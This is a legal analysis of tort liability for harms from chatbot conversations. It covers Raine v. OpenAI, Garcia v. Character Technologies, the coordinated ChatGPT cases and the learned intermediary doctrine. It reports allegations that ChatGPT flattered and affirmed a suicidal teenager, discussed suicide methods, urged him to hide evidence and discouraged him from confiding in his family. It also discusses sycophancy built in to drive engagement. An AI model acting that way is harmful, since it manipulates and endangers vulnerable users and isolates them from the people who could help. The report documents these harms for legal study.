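# Allocating responsibility among AI developers, users and guardians for conversational harms

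## What is in dispute when a chatbot conversation harms someone?

Since 2024, families and users in the United States have sued the companies behind several chatbots over suicides, injuries and breakdowns. They attribute these conversational harms to what a chatbot said or failed to say, often over months. Courts must decide how much of the loss the developer (the company that built the AI model) should bear, how much the user should bear, and whether a guardian, usually a parent, should bear any of it when the user was a child. The rules come mostly from tort law, under which one private party compensates another for an injury, and most of them are much older than chatbots.

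*Raine v. OpenAI* is among the earliest suits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in San Francisco after their son Adam, a 16-year-old high school student in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. No court has yet tested their account, which is in the *First Amended Complaint* filed by their lawyers, Edelson PC.

Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, for geometry, chemistry and Spanish grammar. By late autumn he was writing to it about anxiety and loneliness and had asked whether he had a mental illness. The Raines allege that ChatGPT responded to these messages with affirmation and follow-up questions, that from January 2025 it discussed methods of suicide with him, and that it continued after he uploaded photographs of injuries from earlier attempts. When he wrote that he wanted someone to find the evidence of his plans and stop him,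 it allegedly urged him to hide it. It also offered to draft a suicide note. His mother found his body a few hours after the last exchange.

Much of the complaint concerns OpenAI's decisions rather than individual replies. When the company released ChatGPT in 2022, the chatbot refused to answer questions about self-harm. On 8 May 2024, five days before the launch of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, OpenAI allegedly replaced that rule with instructions to give users who asked about self-harm room to feel heard, never to "change or quit the conversation", and not to encourage self-harm. In February 2025 it removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and instead told the model to take extra care in risky situations. The Raines say Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, and that messages with self-harm language rose tenfold. They blame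 the February change. The timing fits, but a deepening crisis could have caused the same increase without any change in the product, and the court will probably need expert witnesses to distinguish between these explanations.

### The developer, the user and the parents

OpenAI both built the model and ran the chatbot, so in *Raine* there is no separate deployer (a business that offers a chatbot built on a model, often another company's) to share the blame. The Raines are suing three OpenAI companies, the chief executive Sam Altman, and as yet unidentified employees and investors who they say pushed for an early launch. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they allege that OpenAI could have stopped dangerous conversations, pointed users to safety resources or flagged messages for human review, and that it already used this technology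 to block requests for copyrighted material. It could also have kept its 2022 refusal rule, which the parents believe it dropped because refusals cut conversations short and the company wanted engagement.

Adam could have closed the app, called a crisis line, or told his parents or his brother, but it is hard to decide how much weight to give these options. He was 16, and according to his family, ChatGPT's replies discouraged him from confiding in them. After he wrote that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it replied that his brother had met only the version of Adam that Adam let him see. If a jury accepts that such replies were a pattern, it will find it harder to blame him for not telling his family.

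Matthew and Maria Raine could have limited their son's use, read the conversations or asked about them. But parents need some reason to look, and a program known as a homework aid gives them little. Charbel Habib, who is suing OpenAI over the death of his 15-year-old son Mathias in April 2026, recalled that the family felt the boy was "totally safe" and did not worry (*Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, The San Francisco Focal, 2026). Parents' beliefs about a product also depend on what its maker tells them. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, chiefly over unfounded claims of safety. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that the complaints stress, to varying degrees, the claims made to parents.

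The Raines are also the claimants, which complicates any argument about their own conduct. They bring a survival action, which is Adam's own claim continued after his death, and a wrongful death action for their own loss. An accusation that they supervised him poorly bears on the wrongful death claim, because they would collect under it, but its bearing on the survival claim is much less obvious.

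### What the Raines must prove

Negligence is carelessness for which the law makes someone pay, and a claimant has to establish four elements:

- Duty: the defendant owed care to people in the claimant's position. For the Raines, this means that a company offering a chatbot to the public must take reasonable care for its users' safety.
- Breach: the defendant fell short of that care. The Raines point to shortened safety testing before the launch of GPT-4o and to the switch from refusal to continued engagement.
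- Causation: Adam would have lived had OpenAI taken proper care, and his death was a close enough result of the breach for the law to charge it to the company.
- Damage: an actual loss, in this case a death.

Causation is likely to be the hardest issue to resolve. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from a University of Minnesota law journal, predicts that it will decide negligence and wrongful death claims of this kind, and that these claims will depend heavily on the facts of each case. The conversations leave an unusually full written record, which helps both sides because a jury can read what the chatbot produced and what the user brought to the conversation, but the record cannot show what Adam would have done without ChatGPT.

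Under strict product liability, a maker is liable if its product was defective and the defect caused the injury, even if the maker took every reasonable precaution. The Raines allege two kinds of defect and plead each again as negligence in case the strict liability claim fails. They also allege deceptive business practices under California's Unfair Competition Law, as Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* explained.

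The first is a design defect, a flaw in how the maker planned the product. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), California courts have let a claimant prove one by showing either that the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or that its design caused the injury, in which case the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. The Raines attack several features together: a memory that stores personal details, humanlike mannerisms, sycophancy (agreeing with and flattering the user), prompts that keep a conversation going, and availability at every hour. The old refusal rule helps them on the second test, because a safer design that the company once used is plainly feasible. OpenAI can still answer that a program that ends the conversation may leave a desperate person with nobody.

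Design law depends on someone being able to connect a feature to an engineer's choice, which is difficult with language models. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, head of the rival developer Anthropic, as saying that nobody programs a particular sentence into such a system and that its makers cannot say precisely why it chose one word over another. A claimant who had to find the line of code behind a reply would lose. The Raines avoid some of this difficulty by attacking OpenAI's instructions, which people wrote on known dates, but they will still need to show that the instructions shaped the replies Adam received.

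The family's other defect claim is that OpenAI failed to warn about a risk it knew of or should have known of. That risk is psychological dependence and the danger it poses to minors and other vulnerable users. Adam was 16, which makes it less clear whom OpenAI should have warned. A warning on his screen and a warning to his parents would have had different chances of helping, and in either case the family must persuade a jury that somebody would have acted on it.

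A defendant can deny an element of the claim or raise an affirmative defence. The law-firm article *Can a Company Be Liable for Wrongful Death* describes OpenAI's contention that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death, for which OpenAI cites the full chat history and his existing risk factors. This is a denial, so the Raines still have to prove causation. An affirmative defence relies on further facts that defeat or reduce the claim even if the claimant proves every element, and the defendant has to prove those facts. One example would be an argument that Adam's own carelessness contributed to his death.

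### *Garcia* and the question of whether a chatbot is a product

Strict liability applies to products but generally not to services, and courts have usually treated software as a service. The leading ruling on chatbots so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from the federal trial court for the Middle District of Florida. Sewell Setzer began using Character.AI, an app on which users talk with invented characters, soon after he turned 14 in April 2023, and died by suicide less than a year later. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. The Dispatch explained that a judge deciding such a motion assumes everything the claimant alleges is true and asks only whether the claimant could win. On 21 May 2025, Conway let most of the case go forward.

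Conway held that Character.AI is a product only so far as the claims arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", according to the order quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (Edwards, Saxon and Harmon, 2025) lists the defects Garcia alleged: characters programmed with human mannerisms, no check on users' ages, no way to exclude indecent content and no means of reporting problems. Conway accepted that conversations with the characters may have ultimately hurt the boy, but reasoned that those conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

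A missing age check is clearly design and a single cruel sentence is clearly expression, but some traits are harder to classify. Sycophancy, which matters more in *Raine* than either, appears only in the chatbot's sentences, yet the Raines describe it as a setting that the company turned up. Conway did not have to decide whether such a trait is design or expression.

Conway held that Garcia had alleged enough to show that the defendants owed Sewell a duty of care. Under Florida law, people generally have such a duty when their conduct creates a foreseeable risk of harm to others. Conway reasoned that releasing the app to the public created such a risk and that the defendants were in a position to control it. She left for later whether they had taken reasonable care. She also kept Google in the case as the maker of a component part, because Garcia alleged that the app ran on Google's architecture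 and that Google had taken a substantial part in integrating its models. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that represented Garcia, emphasized Conway's refusal to release the founders from the case. Futurism reported that the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress failed.

Conway agreed that Character Technologies could invoke its users' First Amendment right to receive speech. But she declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. She wrote that the companies had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech" (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI system behind these chatbots).

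The parties settled in January 2026, so no court ruled on the merits. *Garcia* is therefore one trial judge's reading of one complaint under Florida law, and no judge in California has to follow it. The law professor Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warned when the ruling came out that early wins of this kind may give claimants false hope about how such cases will end. California's own precedents, from suits against social media companies, conflict. National Law Review's article compares two rulings from 2023. A state trial court dismissed a design claim on the ground that Facebook is more like a service, while a federal court declined to label whole platforms and asked whether each challenged function was a product. The federal court's approach is close to Conway's and would suit the Raines, who attack particular features.

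### The coordinated ChatGPT cases in San Francisco

The next answers will probably come from Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Coordination is a California procedure that puts suits from different counties before one judge when they share questions of fact and law. Each family keeps its own case, unlike in a class action. In November 2025 the claimants in seven suits requested coordination, naming *Raine* as the eighth suit. OpenAI supported the request, but Matthew Raine and First County Bank, the claimant in another suit, opposed it. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court granted it for twelve suits and halted all challenges to the pleadings until a permanent judge took over (*Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). *Raine*, the oldest of the twelve, has since had to proceed on the same schedule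 as the others.

The group has grown quickly, reaching 33 suits by 1 December 2026 according to the San Francisco Focal. At least three of the newer cases came from Tech Justice Law (2026), which announced them in October and expected them to join the group. Two are those of Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who allege that months of conversation with ChatGPT drove them into psychosis and who are now recovering. The third is that of Mathias Habib, whose conversations were about philosophy. His father told KQED, for *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, that "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions, and that the exchanges persuaded the boy that a character like his was bound to suffer.

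Five of the first eight suits concern deaths, and three of the five people who died were adults. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases in S.F. Superior* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, gives their ages as 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. In the other three suits, the claimants are suing for themselves. Rules about children and parents can therefore settle only some of these disputes, while the user's own responsibility comes up in all of them. Four of the eight suits also plead negligence per se, under which breaking a safety statute is itself a breach of duty. The request for coordination cites California's criminal provisions on manslaughter and assisting a suicide. Pairing these provisions with product law is unusual, and it would let the claimants avoid arguing over what reasonable care requires of a chatbot company.

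The cases are still at an early stage. In August 2026 Judge Ethan Schulman, who now oversees them, approved a leadership team for the claimants, with four co-lead lawyers, a liaison and a steering committee of six, and told them to avoid undue disagreement and delay, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By early December 2026 he appears not to have ruled on the pleadings or set a trial date. OpenAI maintains in its filings that ChatGPT is a software-based service. If Schulman agrees, the strict liability claims fail and the families must prove negligence.

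Another court could rule first. In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg declined to pause a wrongful death suit over ChatGPT's alleged role in two deaths, because the state proceedings would not resolve all of its claims (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). A separate federal suit in Florida concerns a victim of the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, who was hurt by another person's use of the chatbot. Florida sued in June and the other attorneys general sued in October, which put overlapping claims before nine state courts.

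### Two defences that could end a case early

Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars civil claims that would hold an online service liable for publishing material that someone else supplied. Where it applies, the judge dismisses the claim, and no jury compares the company's fault with the user's or the parents'. Social media companies have relied on it successfully. A chatbot company has a weaker argument for this protection because its own system composes the replies, even if a user's message prompts them and other people's writing went into the training. The *Garcia* defendants did not base their motion on Section 230, and Schulman does not seem to have ruled on it.

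The First Amendment would work in much the same way. If a chatbot's output is protected speech, a court cannot award damages merely because it did harm, outside narrow exceptions such as incitement. Character Technologies put this argument first in its motion to dismiss. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) summarises the argument as a claim that the Constitution forbids tort liability against media and technology companies for allegedly harmful speech. Conway's answer was provisional, and *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, called her analysis cursory. In July 2025 she refused to certify the question for an early appeal, and the case then settled, so no higher court considered the question in that case. A company that won this argument might still be liable for missing age checks, because that claim does not depend on anything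 the chatbot said.

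## When may a manufacturer warn someone other than the user?

A manufacturer must ordinarily warn the people who use its product. If OpenAI owed Adam Raine a warning about psychological dependence, it would ordinarily have had to give that warning to him directly. The main exception concerns prescription drugs and medical devices, whose makers may warn the doctor and rely on the doctor to tell the patient about the risks. American lawyers call this rule the learned intermediary doctrine. A looser rule, the sophisticated intermediary doctrine, helps a supplier that sells a dangerous material to a buyer who understands it and is likely to pass a warning on. A chatbot company that argues it could properly warn someone else, such as a parent, will have to draw on one of these two rules, and the strength of its argument will depend on the reasons behind that rule.

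### From the maker to the doctor

Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a drug's maker tells physicians what it knows about the drug's risks through package inserts, letters and visits from sales representatives. A physician then weighs those risks against the benefits for a particular patient and decides whether to prescribe the drug and what to tell the patient about it. If the drug injures the patient and the patient sues the maker for failure to warn, the court asks whether the maker gave the physician adequate information. If the maker did, the claim fails even if the physician never mentioned the risk to the patient.

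Causation also depends on the physician. A patient who shows that the warning was poor may still lose if a better one would not have changed what the physician did. A company that warned badly can therefore avoid liability if the physician had learned of the risk elsewhere and prescribed the drug anyway. Courts disagree about who must prove causation, as O'Hern (1999) explained for the Supreme Court of New Jersey in *Saray Perez, et al. v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc., et al*. Some presume that a properly warned physician would not have prescribed the drug and require the company to disprove it, while others require the patient to prove it.

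A New York trial court applied the rule in 1948, before it had a name, when it dismissed a suit over the death of a 13-month-old child who had received too large a dose of a prescription medicine. The court reasoned that the manufacturer had told the family nothing and had no reason to think that a physician would set aside his own knowledge of dosage. In *State of West Virginia ex rel. Johnson & Johnson Corporation v. Karl*, Chief Justice Davis (2007) quotes a limit the court placed on its ruling, that the same complaint would have been sufficient if the company had sold the medicine to the public without a prescription.

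The phrase "learned intermediary" comes from *Sterling Drug, Inc., a Corp. v. Maxine F. Cornish* (1967), a decision of the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, which lawyers usually cite as a 1966 case. Maxine Cornish took Aralen, Sterling's brand of chloroquine, every day for about four years, and it permanently damaged her eyesight. Chloroquine destroys part of the retina in a small percentage of users, and nobody could tell in advance which ones. Sterling argued that it had no duty to warn when only a few unusually sensitive people were at risk. Courts had accepted that argument from makers of goods sold over the counter, partly because a label about an allergy is useless to a buyer who does not know she has it. The Eighth Circuit answered that a prescription drug is different because a doctor stands between maker and patient. If the doctor knows the early symptoms, he or she can watch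 for them, so a warning has an excellent chance of preventing the injury.

Courts thus first used the intermediary as a reason to hold a drug company liable. In 1960 Sterling had revised the product card its representatives gave to doctors, but it did not write to all doctors until January 1963, the month after Cornish stopped taking the drug. The court upheld her $80,000 judgment.

Sterling also blamed Cornish's doctors for not keeping up with the medical literature. The court refused to let the jury consider this. If Sterling had failed to make reasonable efforts to warn the doctors, it was liable "regardless of anything the doctors may or may not have done", and if it had made those efforts, it owed Cornish nothing. Under this rule, the maker and the doctor never share the loss on a warning claim, because the maker's liability depends only on its own efforts to warn the doctor.

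Lawyers and judges disagreed about how many states had adopted the doctrine, with published counts ranging from 34 to 48. Some counts included lower courts and federal judges' predictions about state law. In 2007, Davis counted only states whose legislature or highest court had adopted it and found 22. One of them is California, where the coordinated ChatGPT cases are pending. Its Supreme Court adopted the doctrine for prescription drugs in 1973.

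The modern wording comes from the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Its "Restatements" summarise American law but bind a court only once the court adopts them. Under section 6(d) of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, which O'Hern quotes, a manufacturer must give reasonable warnings to prescribers and other health-care providers "in a position to reduce the risks of harm". It must warn the patient directly when it knows, or has reason to know, that those providers will not be in that position. The institute considered a further exception for drugs advertised to the public but left the question to the courts.

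### Four premises

Judges have defended the doctrine with lists of different lengths. Most of their reasons fall under four premises about the intermediary:

1. The intermediary knows more than the user. Prescription drugs are complex and vary in their effects. Some courts also feared that a patient who received the full technical information would misjudge it and refuse a drug he or she needed.
2. The intermediary knows the individual user. A doctor can ask about other illnesses and other medicines and adjust the advice, whereas a printed label addresses everybody alike.
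3. The intermediary controls access to the product. Patients cannot lawfully obtain the drug without a prescription, so a doctor who thinks it unsuitable can withhold it.
4. The intermediary is a better channel than a direct warning. Pharmacists used to dispense drugs from bulk containers, without the maker's leaflet, and makers had few other ways to reach patients. Courts also worried that a warning from the company would undermine the patient's trust in the doctor.

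The third premise matters more than it seems to, because the need for a prescription guarantees that a doctor considers each patient before the drug can do any harm. An expert who can only advise may never meet the user. The first exceptions to the doctrine arose when a prescription product reached people without a doctor considering each of them first.

### Vaccination clinics and the pill

Wyeth Laboratories was licensed to sell its Type III oral polio vaccine only on prescription. In March 1963 Glynn Davis, a healthy 39-year-old, took it at a mass immunization clinic in West Yellowstone, Montana. The town had no doctor, so a pharmacist gave out the vaccine. Davis showed symptoms of polio within thirty days, and the disease left him paralysed from the waist down.

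Federal health officials had reported six months earlier that the vaccine appeared to cause polio in a very few adults. Wyeth put excerpts from the report on a leaflet in each 100-dose bottle, but the pharmacist did not read it. A Wyeth salesman who was managing the campaign for the local medical society learned of the report and told the society, but nobody told the pharmacist. The salesman also sent posters to West Yellowstone urging people to "KO Polio", with no mention of a risk.

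In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc.*, Wyeth argued that a danger of less than one in a million was too small to matter. Judge Merrill (1968) rejected this purely statistical approach. Officials had predicted that about 0.9 adults in a million would catch polio naturally in 1962, so Davis ran roughly the same risk with the vaccine as without it and could reasonably have declined it. Merrill required a warning whenever the danger calls for "a true choice judgment, medical or personal". Either Davis or a doctor could have made that judgment, but neither did at this clinic.

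Merrill's remedy allowed some use of intermediaries. LSU Law Center's *Mass Immunization Exception to the Learned Intermediary Defense* quotes the holding that Wyeth had to warn the consumer "or make adequate provision for his being warned". Wyeth could therefore have relied on the pharmacist if it had made sure that he knew of the risk and warned the people who came to him.

In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), a registered nurse at a clinic gave the vaccine to eight-month-old Anita Reyes, whose doctors diagnosed paralytic polio a little over two weeks later. The nurse recalled reading Wyeth's leaflet but passed on no warning, according to LSU Law Center's *Court Rejects Nurses as Learned Intermediaries for Mass Immunizations*. The appeals court followed Merrill's reasoning. The nurse knew more about the vaccine than the family did and was an obvious person to pass a warning to Anita's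 parents. But no physician was present to weigh the risk for Anita, so the second premise failed even though the first arguably held. The exception does not apply to every vaccine. In 1989, New Jersey's highest court applied the ordinary doctrine to the combined diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine.

Oral contraceptives were a harder case because a doctor did prescribe them. In *MacDonald v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp.* (1985), a woman alleged that the pill had caused her stroke. The highest court of Massachusetts held that the manufacturer had to warn users directly. By O'Hern's account, the court reasoned that a woman often chose the pill herself and saw her doctor about it only once a year, which left the doctor in a passive role and gave her few chances to ask questions. The court indicated that it would keep the usual doctrine for other prescription drugs.

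The highest court of Arkansas disagreed in 1991 and applied the doctrine to oral contraceptives. The prescription gave the doctor the same formal control in both states, but the courts differed over whether that control is enough when the user has in practice already decided. Section 6(d) does not wholly settle this, since a busy doctor may be "in a position" to reduce a risk but never discuss it.

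### Drug companies that advertise to patients

Advertising weakened the fourth premise. Wyeth's contraceptive Norplant consisted of six capsules that a doctor implanted under the skin of a woman's arm. Women who sued in New Jersey alleged that Wyeth began advertising it in 1991, on television and in magazines such as *Glamour* and *Cosmopolitan*, and that the advertisements praised its convenience but did not mention side effects or the pain and scarring that removal could cause. The lower courts dismissed the claims of five test plaintiffs because Wyeth had warned their doctors.

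The Supreme Court of New Jersey reversed by a vote of five to two. O'Hern wrote for the majority that drug companies had spent $1.3 billion on consumer advertising in 1998 and could hardly claim that they were unable to reach patients. They also could not object that a direct warning would intrude on the doctor-patient relationship when their advertisements encouraged patients to ask for a drug by name. He also doubted that doctors were still passing warnings on. In a 1997 federal survey of 1,000 patients, only a third said that their doctors had told them about dangerous side effects of the drugs they were taking. He conceded that the complexity of medical information might still be a reason to direct warnings to the doctor.

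O'Hern imposed a narrow duty. A company that only supplied information to doctors and did not advertise still owed patients no separate warning. For companies that did advertise, he distinguished between leaving a patient uninformed and misinforming her while promoting the product. He also presumed that a company's warnings were adequate if they complied with Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules, and he expected compliance to decide nearly every case. No federal agency approves the warnings on general-purpose chatbots in this way, so a court that applied his duty to a chatbot would have no existing equivalent of that presumption.

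He also dropped the all-or-nothing approach to the doctor's conduct. He imagined a diabetic who asks for an advertised drug and an overworked doctor who never asks about diabetes. The doctor's failure would not automatically release the company. A jury could find that both had contributed to the injury and apportion the loss between them. This is the most useful part of the decision for this report because it treats an intermediary's carelessness as a reason to divide responsibility.

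Norplant was an awkward product on which to build such a rule, as O'Hern admitted. Only a physician could implant it, so the third premise still held in full. The two dissenting justices objected instead that New Jersey's legislature had already written the learned intermediary doctrine into its product liability statute, and that the court should not make exceptions to it.

West Virginia's highest court went further in 2007 and rejected the learned intermediary doctrine entirely. Nancy Gellner had died on the third day after she began taking Propulsid, which her doctor had prescribed and given her as samples. The manufacturer, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, asked the courts to exclude any suggestion that it should have warned her directly. The court called the traditional justifications for the doctrine "largely outdated and unpersuasive". It said the doctrine had developed before companies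 advertised prescription drugs to consumers, and that spending on such advertising had risen from $12 million in 1989 to $2.38 billion in 2001. Patients now arrived with a drug in mind, and doctors complained of pressure to prescribe it.

Justice Maynard (2007), who agreed with the result in *State of West Virginia ex rel. Johnson & Johnson Corporation v. Karl*, was concerned that if a patient sued over a heavily advertised drug, the doctrine would keep the small-town doctor in the lawsuit and let the drug manufacturer out. The doctrine lets the manufacturer out only if it warned the doctor properly. Gellner's doctor intended to prove that it had not, in which case her estate could have won even under the doctrine.

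The facts of *Karl* did not fit the court's reasoning especially well. The Federalist Society's *West Virginia Supreme Court Strikes Down Learned Intermediary Rule* pointed out that consumer advertising was not at issue. The manufacturer also contended that Gellner's medical conditions and other medicines made Propulsid unsuitable for her. If so, her safety depended on information her doctor was best placed to have, and the second premise is strongest in such a case. Two of the five justices on the Supreme Court of Appeals of West Virginia (2007) dissented, and Justice Albright argued for the doctrine with the Restatement's exceptions, which would have allowed for a patient whose doctor had not really made the choice.

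The ruling lasted less than nine years, until the West Virginia Legislature's *Adequate pharmaceutical warnings; limiting civil liability for manufacturers or sellers* took effect in May 2016. Under that statute, a claimant must prove that the maker unreasonably failed to warn health-care providers who could have reduced the risk. Mondaq's *New and Noteworthy* observed that the statute left out the Restatement's exception for patients whose providers cannot help them. Washington Legal Foundation's *West Virginia Legislatively Recognizes the Learned Intermediary Doctrine* (2016) counted West Virginia as the 38th state to adopt the doctrine.

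Texas reached the opposite conclusion from New Jersey. Patricia Hamilton developed a lupus-like syndrome after treatment with Remicade, a prescription drug made by Centocor. The package insert warned doctors of this syndrome, but Hamilton had watched an informational video from the company at a clinic, and she argued that the company should have warned her too. An intermediate court agreed and created an exception for direct advertising. The Texas Supreme Court unanimously reversed in *Centocor v. Hamilton* (2012), holding that once a company has adequately warned the prescribers, "it has no further duty to warn the end users directly" (quoted in Meece, Phillips and Shoebotham, 2012: *Texas Supreme Court Rejects Direct-to-Consumer Exception to Learned-Intermediary Doctrine*).

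Hamilton had a weak case on causation. The Texas Lawbook reported that she had talked to her doctor and decided to take the drug before she saw the video, so it could not have persuaded her. The court left open the possibility of an exception on other facts. Hamilton also lost under the ordinary rule because she had not proved that a different warning to her doctors would have prevented the injury, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Landmark Texas Supreme Court Decision*.

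Most courts have sided with Texas. The Texas justices noted that, outside West Virginia, most judges had declined to follow New Jersey (American Medical News, 2012). *The Learned Intermediary Doctrine* (Girod, 2007), one academic defence of the doctrine, presents it as an efficient way to protect patients. Now that West Virginia's legislature has reversed its court, a company that advertises a prescription drug can expect the traditional defence to work in most of the country.

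But that majority developed in cases about products that a doctor still had to prescribe. The Texas court said the doctrine "generally applies within the context of a physician-patient relationship", as quoted in Gordon Rees Scully Mansukhani's *Texas Adopts Learned Intermediary Doctrine*. *Centocor* would not have helped Wyeth in the West Yellowstone clinic case. Drug companies' lawyers have begun to consider this gap. Winston & Strawn's *A New Intermediary* (2025) discusses what happens to the doctrine when an AI system gives a patient medical advice without any doctor.

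### Suppliers who rely on a knowledgeable buyer

The sophisticated intermediary doctrine can apply even when the intermediary is not a doctor. It developed from comment n to section 388 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), which deals with dangerous goods that pass through several hands. Under that comment, a warning to the first buyer is enough only if the supplier has good reason to expect that it will reach the people it is meant to protect. How much assurance is reasonable depends on the seriousness and likelihood of the harm, the character of the buyer, and the burden of warning people directly.

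The rule protected a manufacturer of ski bindings in a 1990 Californian case. The manufacturer knew that its bindings might not release properly when fitted to a certain kind of untreated plastic boot. It told a rental shop about the problem and explained how to recognise and treat the boots, but it did not warn individual skiers. A skier was injured in a fall when a binding failed to release, and sued. The appeal court found that the manufacturer had done enough, because it had no effective way to reach the shop's customers and the shop had its own legal duty to warn them.

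The Supreme Court of California formally adopted the doctrine in *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc.* (2016). Between 1969 and 1979, William Webb, a warehouseman and truck driver, handled dusty cement pipe made by Johns-Manville, then the country's largest maker of asbestos products. The pipe had no warning label, and nobody told him that the dust could cause cancer. In 2011 he was diagnosed with mesothelioma, a fatal cancer that asbestos causes. Special Electric had brokered sales of crocidolite, the most dangerous form of asbestos, to Johns-Manville, and traces of it ended up in the pipe.

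Special Electric argued that it did not need to warn a company that knew so much about asbestos. The jury assigned 49 per cent of the fault to Johns-Manville, 18 per cent to Special Electric and 33 per cent to others. The trial judge then set aside the verdict against Special Electric. The Supreme Court held that this was wrong, because the defence has two parts and a buyer's expertise can satisfy only the first.

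The supplier must either warn the buyer adequately or sell to a buyer that it knows is aware, or should be aware, of the specific danger. It must also actually and reasonably rely on the buyer to warn people further down the supply chain. This is an affirmative defence, so the supplier has to prove both requirements, and the jury usually decides whether its reliance was reasonable. The rule is the same whether the claimant pleads strict liability or negligence.

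The court took three considerations from the *Restatement (Third)* to judge whether reliance is reasonable:

- The gravity of the risk. A supplier of something extremely dangerous may have to ask the buyer how it warns its own customers.
- The likelihood that the buyer will pass the warning on. A buyer's knowledge, reputation and legal duty to warn all count in the supplier's favour. A buyer may also have a commercial reason to keep quiet, since a warning can make its product less attractive, and a supplier cannot ignore known signs that the message may not get through.
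- The feasibility and effectiveness of warning users directly. A company that ships raw material in tank trucks usually cannot identify the eventual users, but one that sells packaged goods can print a warning on the package.

Almost every point weighed against Special Electric. It offered no evidence that it ever relied on Johns-Manville to warn anyone. Johns-Manville had known since the 1930s that asbestos was hazardous, but nobody proved that it knew of the particular danger of crocidolite, which a Special Electric salesman had described to customers as safer than other kinds. A former Johns-Manville employee testified that the company had not even warned its own workers before the mid-1970s. The jury could reasonably conclude that Johns-Manville could not be relied on to pass on a warning.

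*Webb* matters for the ChatGPT cases because it binds the trial court in San Francisco, and its test is more flexible than the rule for prescription drugs. A judge could consider whether a warning was likely to reach the user through many kinds of intermediary. A developer that licenses its model to another company for its chatbot might try to use the defence. In *Raine*, OpenAI ran the chatbot itself, so it had no buyer to rely on. The third consideration would also count heavily against OpenAI because it could show Adam a warning whenever he opened the app.

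Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye agreed that Special Electric should pay but thought the majority's test too generous to suppliers. Warning a direct buyer is a small burden, she wrote, so a supplier that gives no warning should have the defence only if it knows that the buyer is actually aware of the danger. She also objected to the majority's assumption that raw-material suppliers have no easy way to contact end users. The most recent case the majority cited on that point was 15 years old, and she thought that information technology might since have made it possible to find and warn those users.

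## Does a doctor or other professional stand between a chatbot and its user?

When someone asks ChatGPT about a medicine, no doctor has to approve the question or read the reply. The same kind of model can run inside a hospital's records system, where a doctor sees its suggestion first, or behind a school's homework helper, where the school decides which pupils may log in. A developer that hopes to meet its duty by warning someone other than the user needs an intermediary like that doctor or school.

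The learned intermediary doctrine assumes that the professional knows more than the user, knows the user individually, controls access to the product and can warn the user better than the maker can. How well these assumptions hold varies considerably across the three arrangements.

| Premise | A doctor uses an AI tool | A business or school offers a developer's model | A member of the public uses a general chatbot |
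|---|---|---|---|
| Knows more than the user | Yes about medicine, doubtful about the model's errors | Rarely, as far as the model is concerned | Nobody is in between |
| Knows the individual user | Yes | A school often does, an online shop rarely | Only if the user has a doctor and confides in them |
| Controls access | Yes | Yes | No |
| Better channel than a direct warning | Yes | Often | No, the developer can put a warning on the screen |

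### A doctor who uses an AI tool

Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, distinguish AI that advises clinicians from AI that advises patients directly. In the first case, the AI flags a drug interaction or suggests a dose change in the patient's electronic record, and a doctor decides what to do before the patient hears anything. They think the doctrine may still protect the developer in this case if the patient sues for failure to warn. The FDA also assumes that clinicians supervise such software in guidance it revised in January 2026.

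This doctor knows the patient and can ignore the suggestion, but the doctrine also assumes that the doctor knows better than the developer when a suggestion is wrong, which is doubtful. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* argues that when a language model produces a fluent chain of invented evidence, the developer is better placed than the doctor to detect the failure. *Beyond Automation* accepts the doctrine as an analogy but says it fits poorly where an individual clinician cannot realistically check what the system did.

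Doctors who knew that chloroquine could damage the retina could check a patient for early symptoms, but a doctor who knows only that a model sometimes invents evidence has to check every answer, which removes much of the reason for using the model. A warning would be more useful if it named a specific weakness, such as a class of drugs whose interactions the model tends to miss.

Keeping a doctor between the chatbot and the patient also shifts some of the loss to the doctor. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI research, expects hospitals and practitioners to face more liability when tools rely on a person in the loop, because an error may be connected to how the person and the tool interacted. *AI in Health Care*, an alert from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, warns that providers who approve AI assessments without independent judgment risk negligence claims. The patient could still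 sue over the tool's design, since the learned intermediary doctrine covers only warnings.

### A patient who asks the chatbot directly

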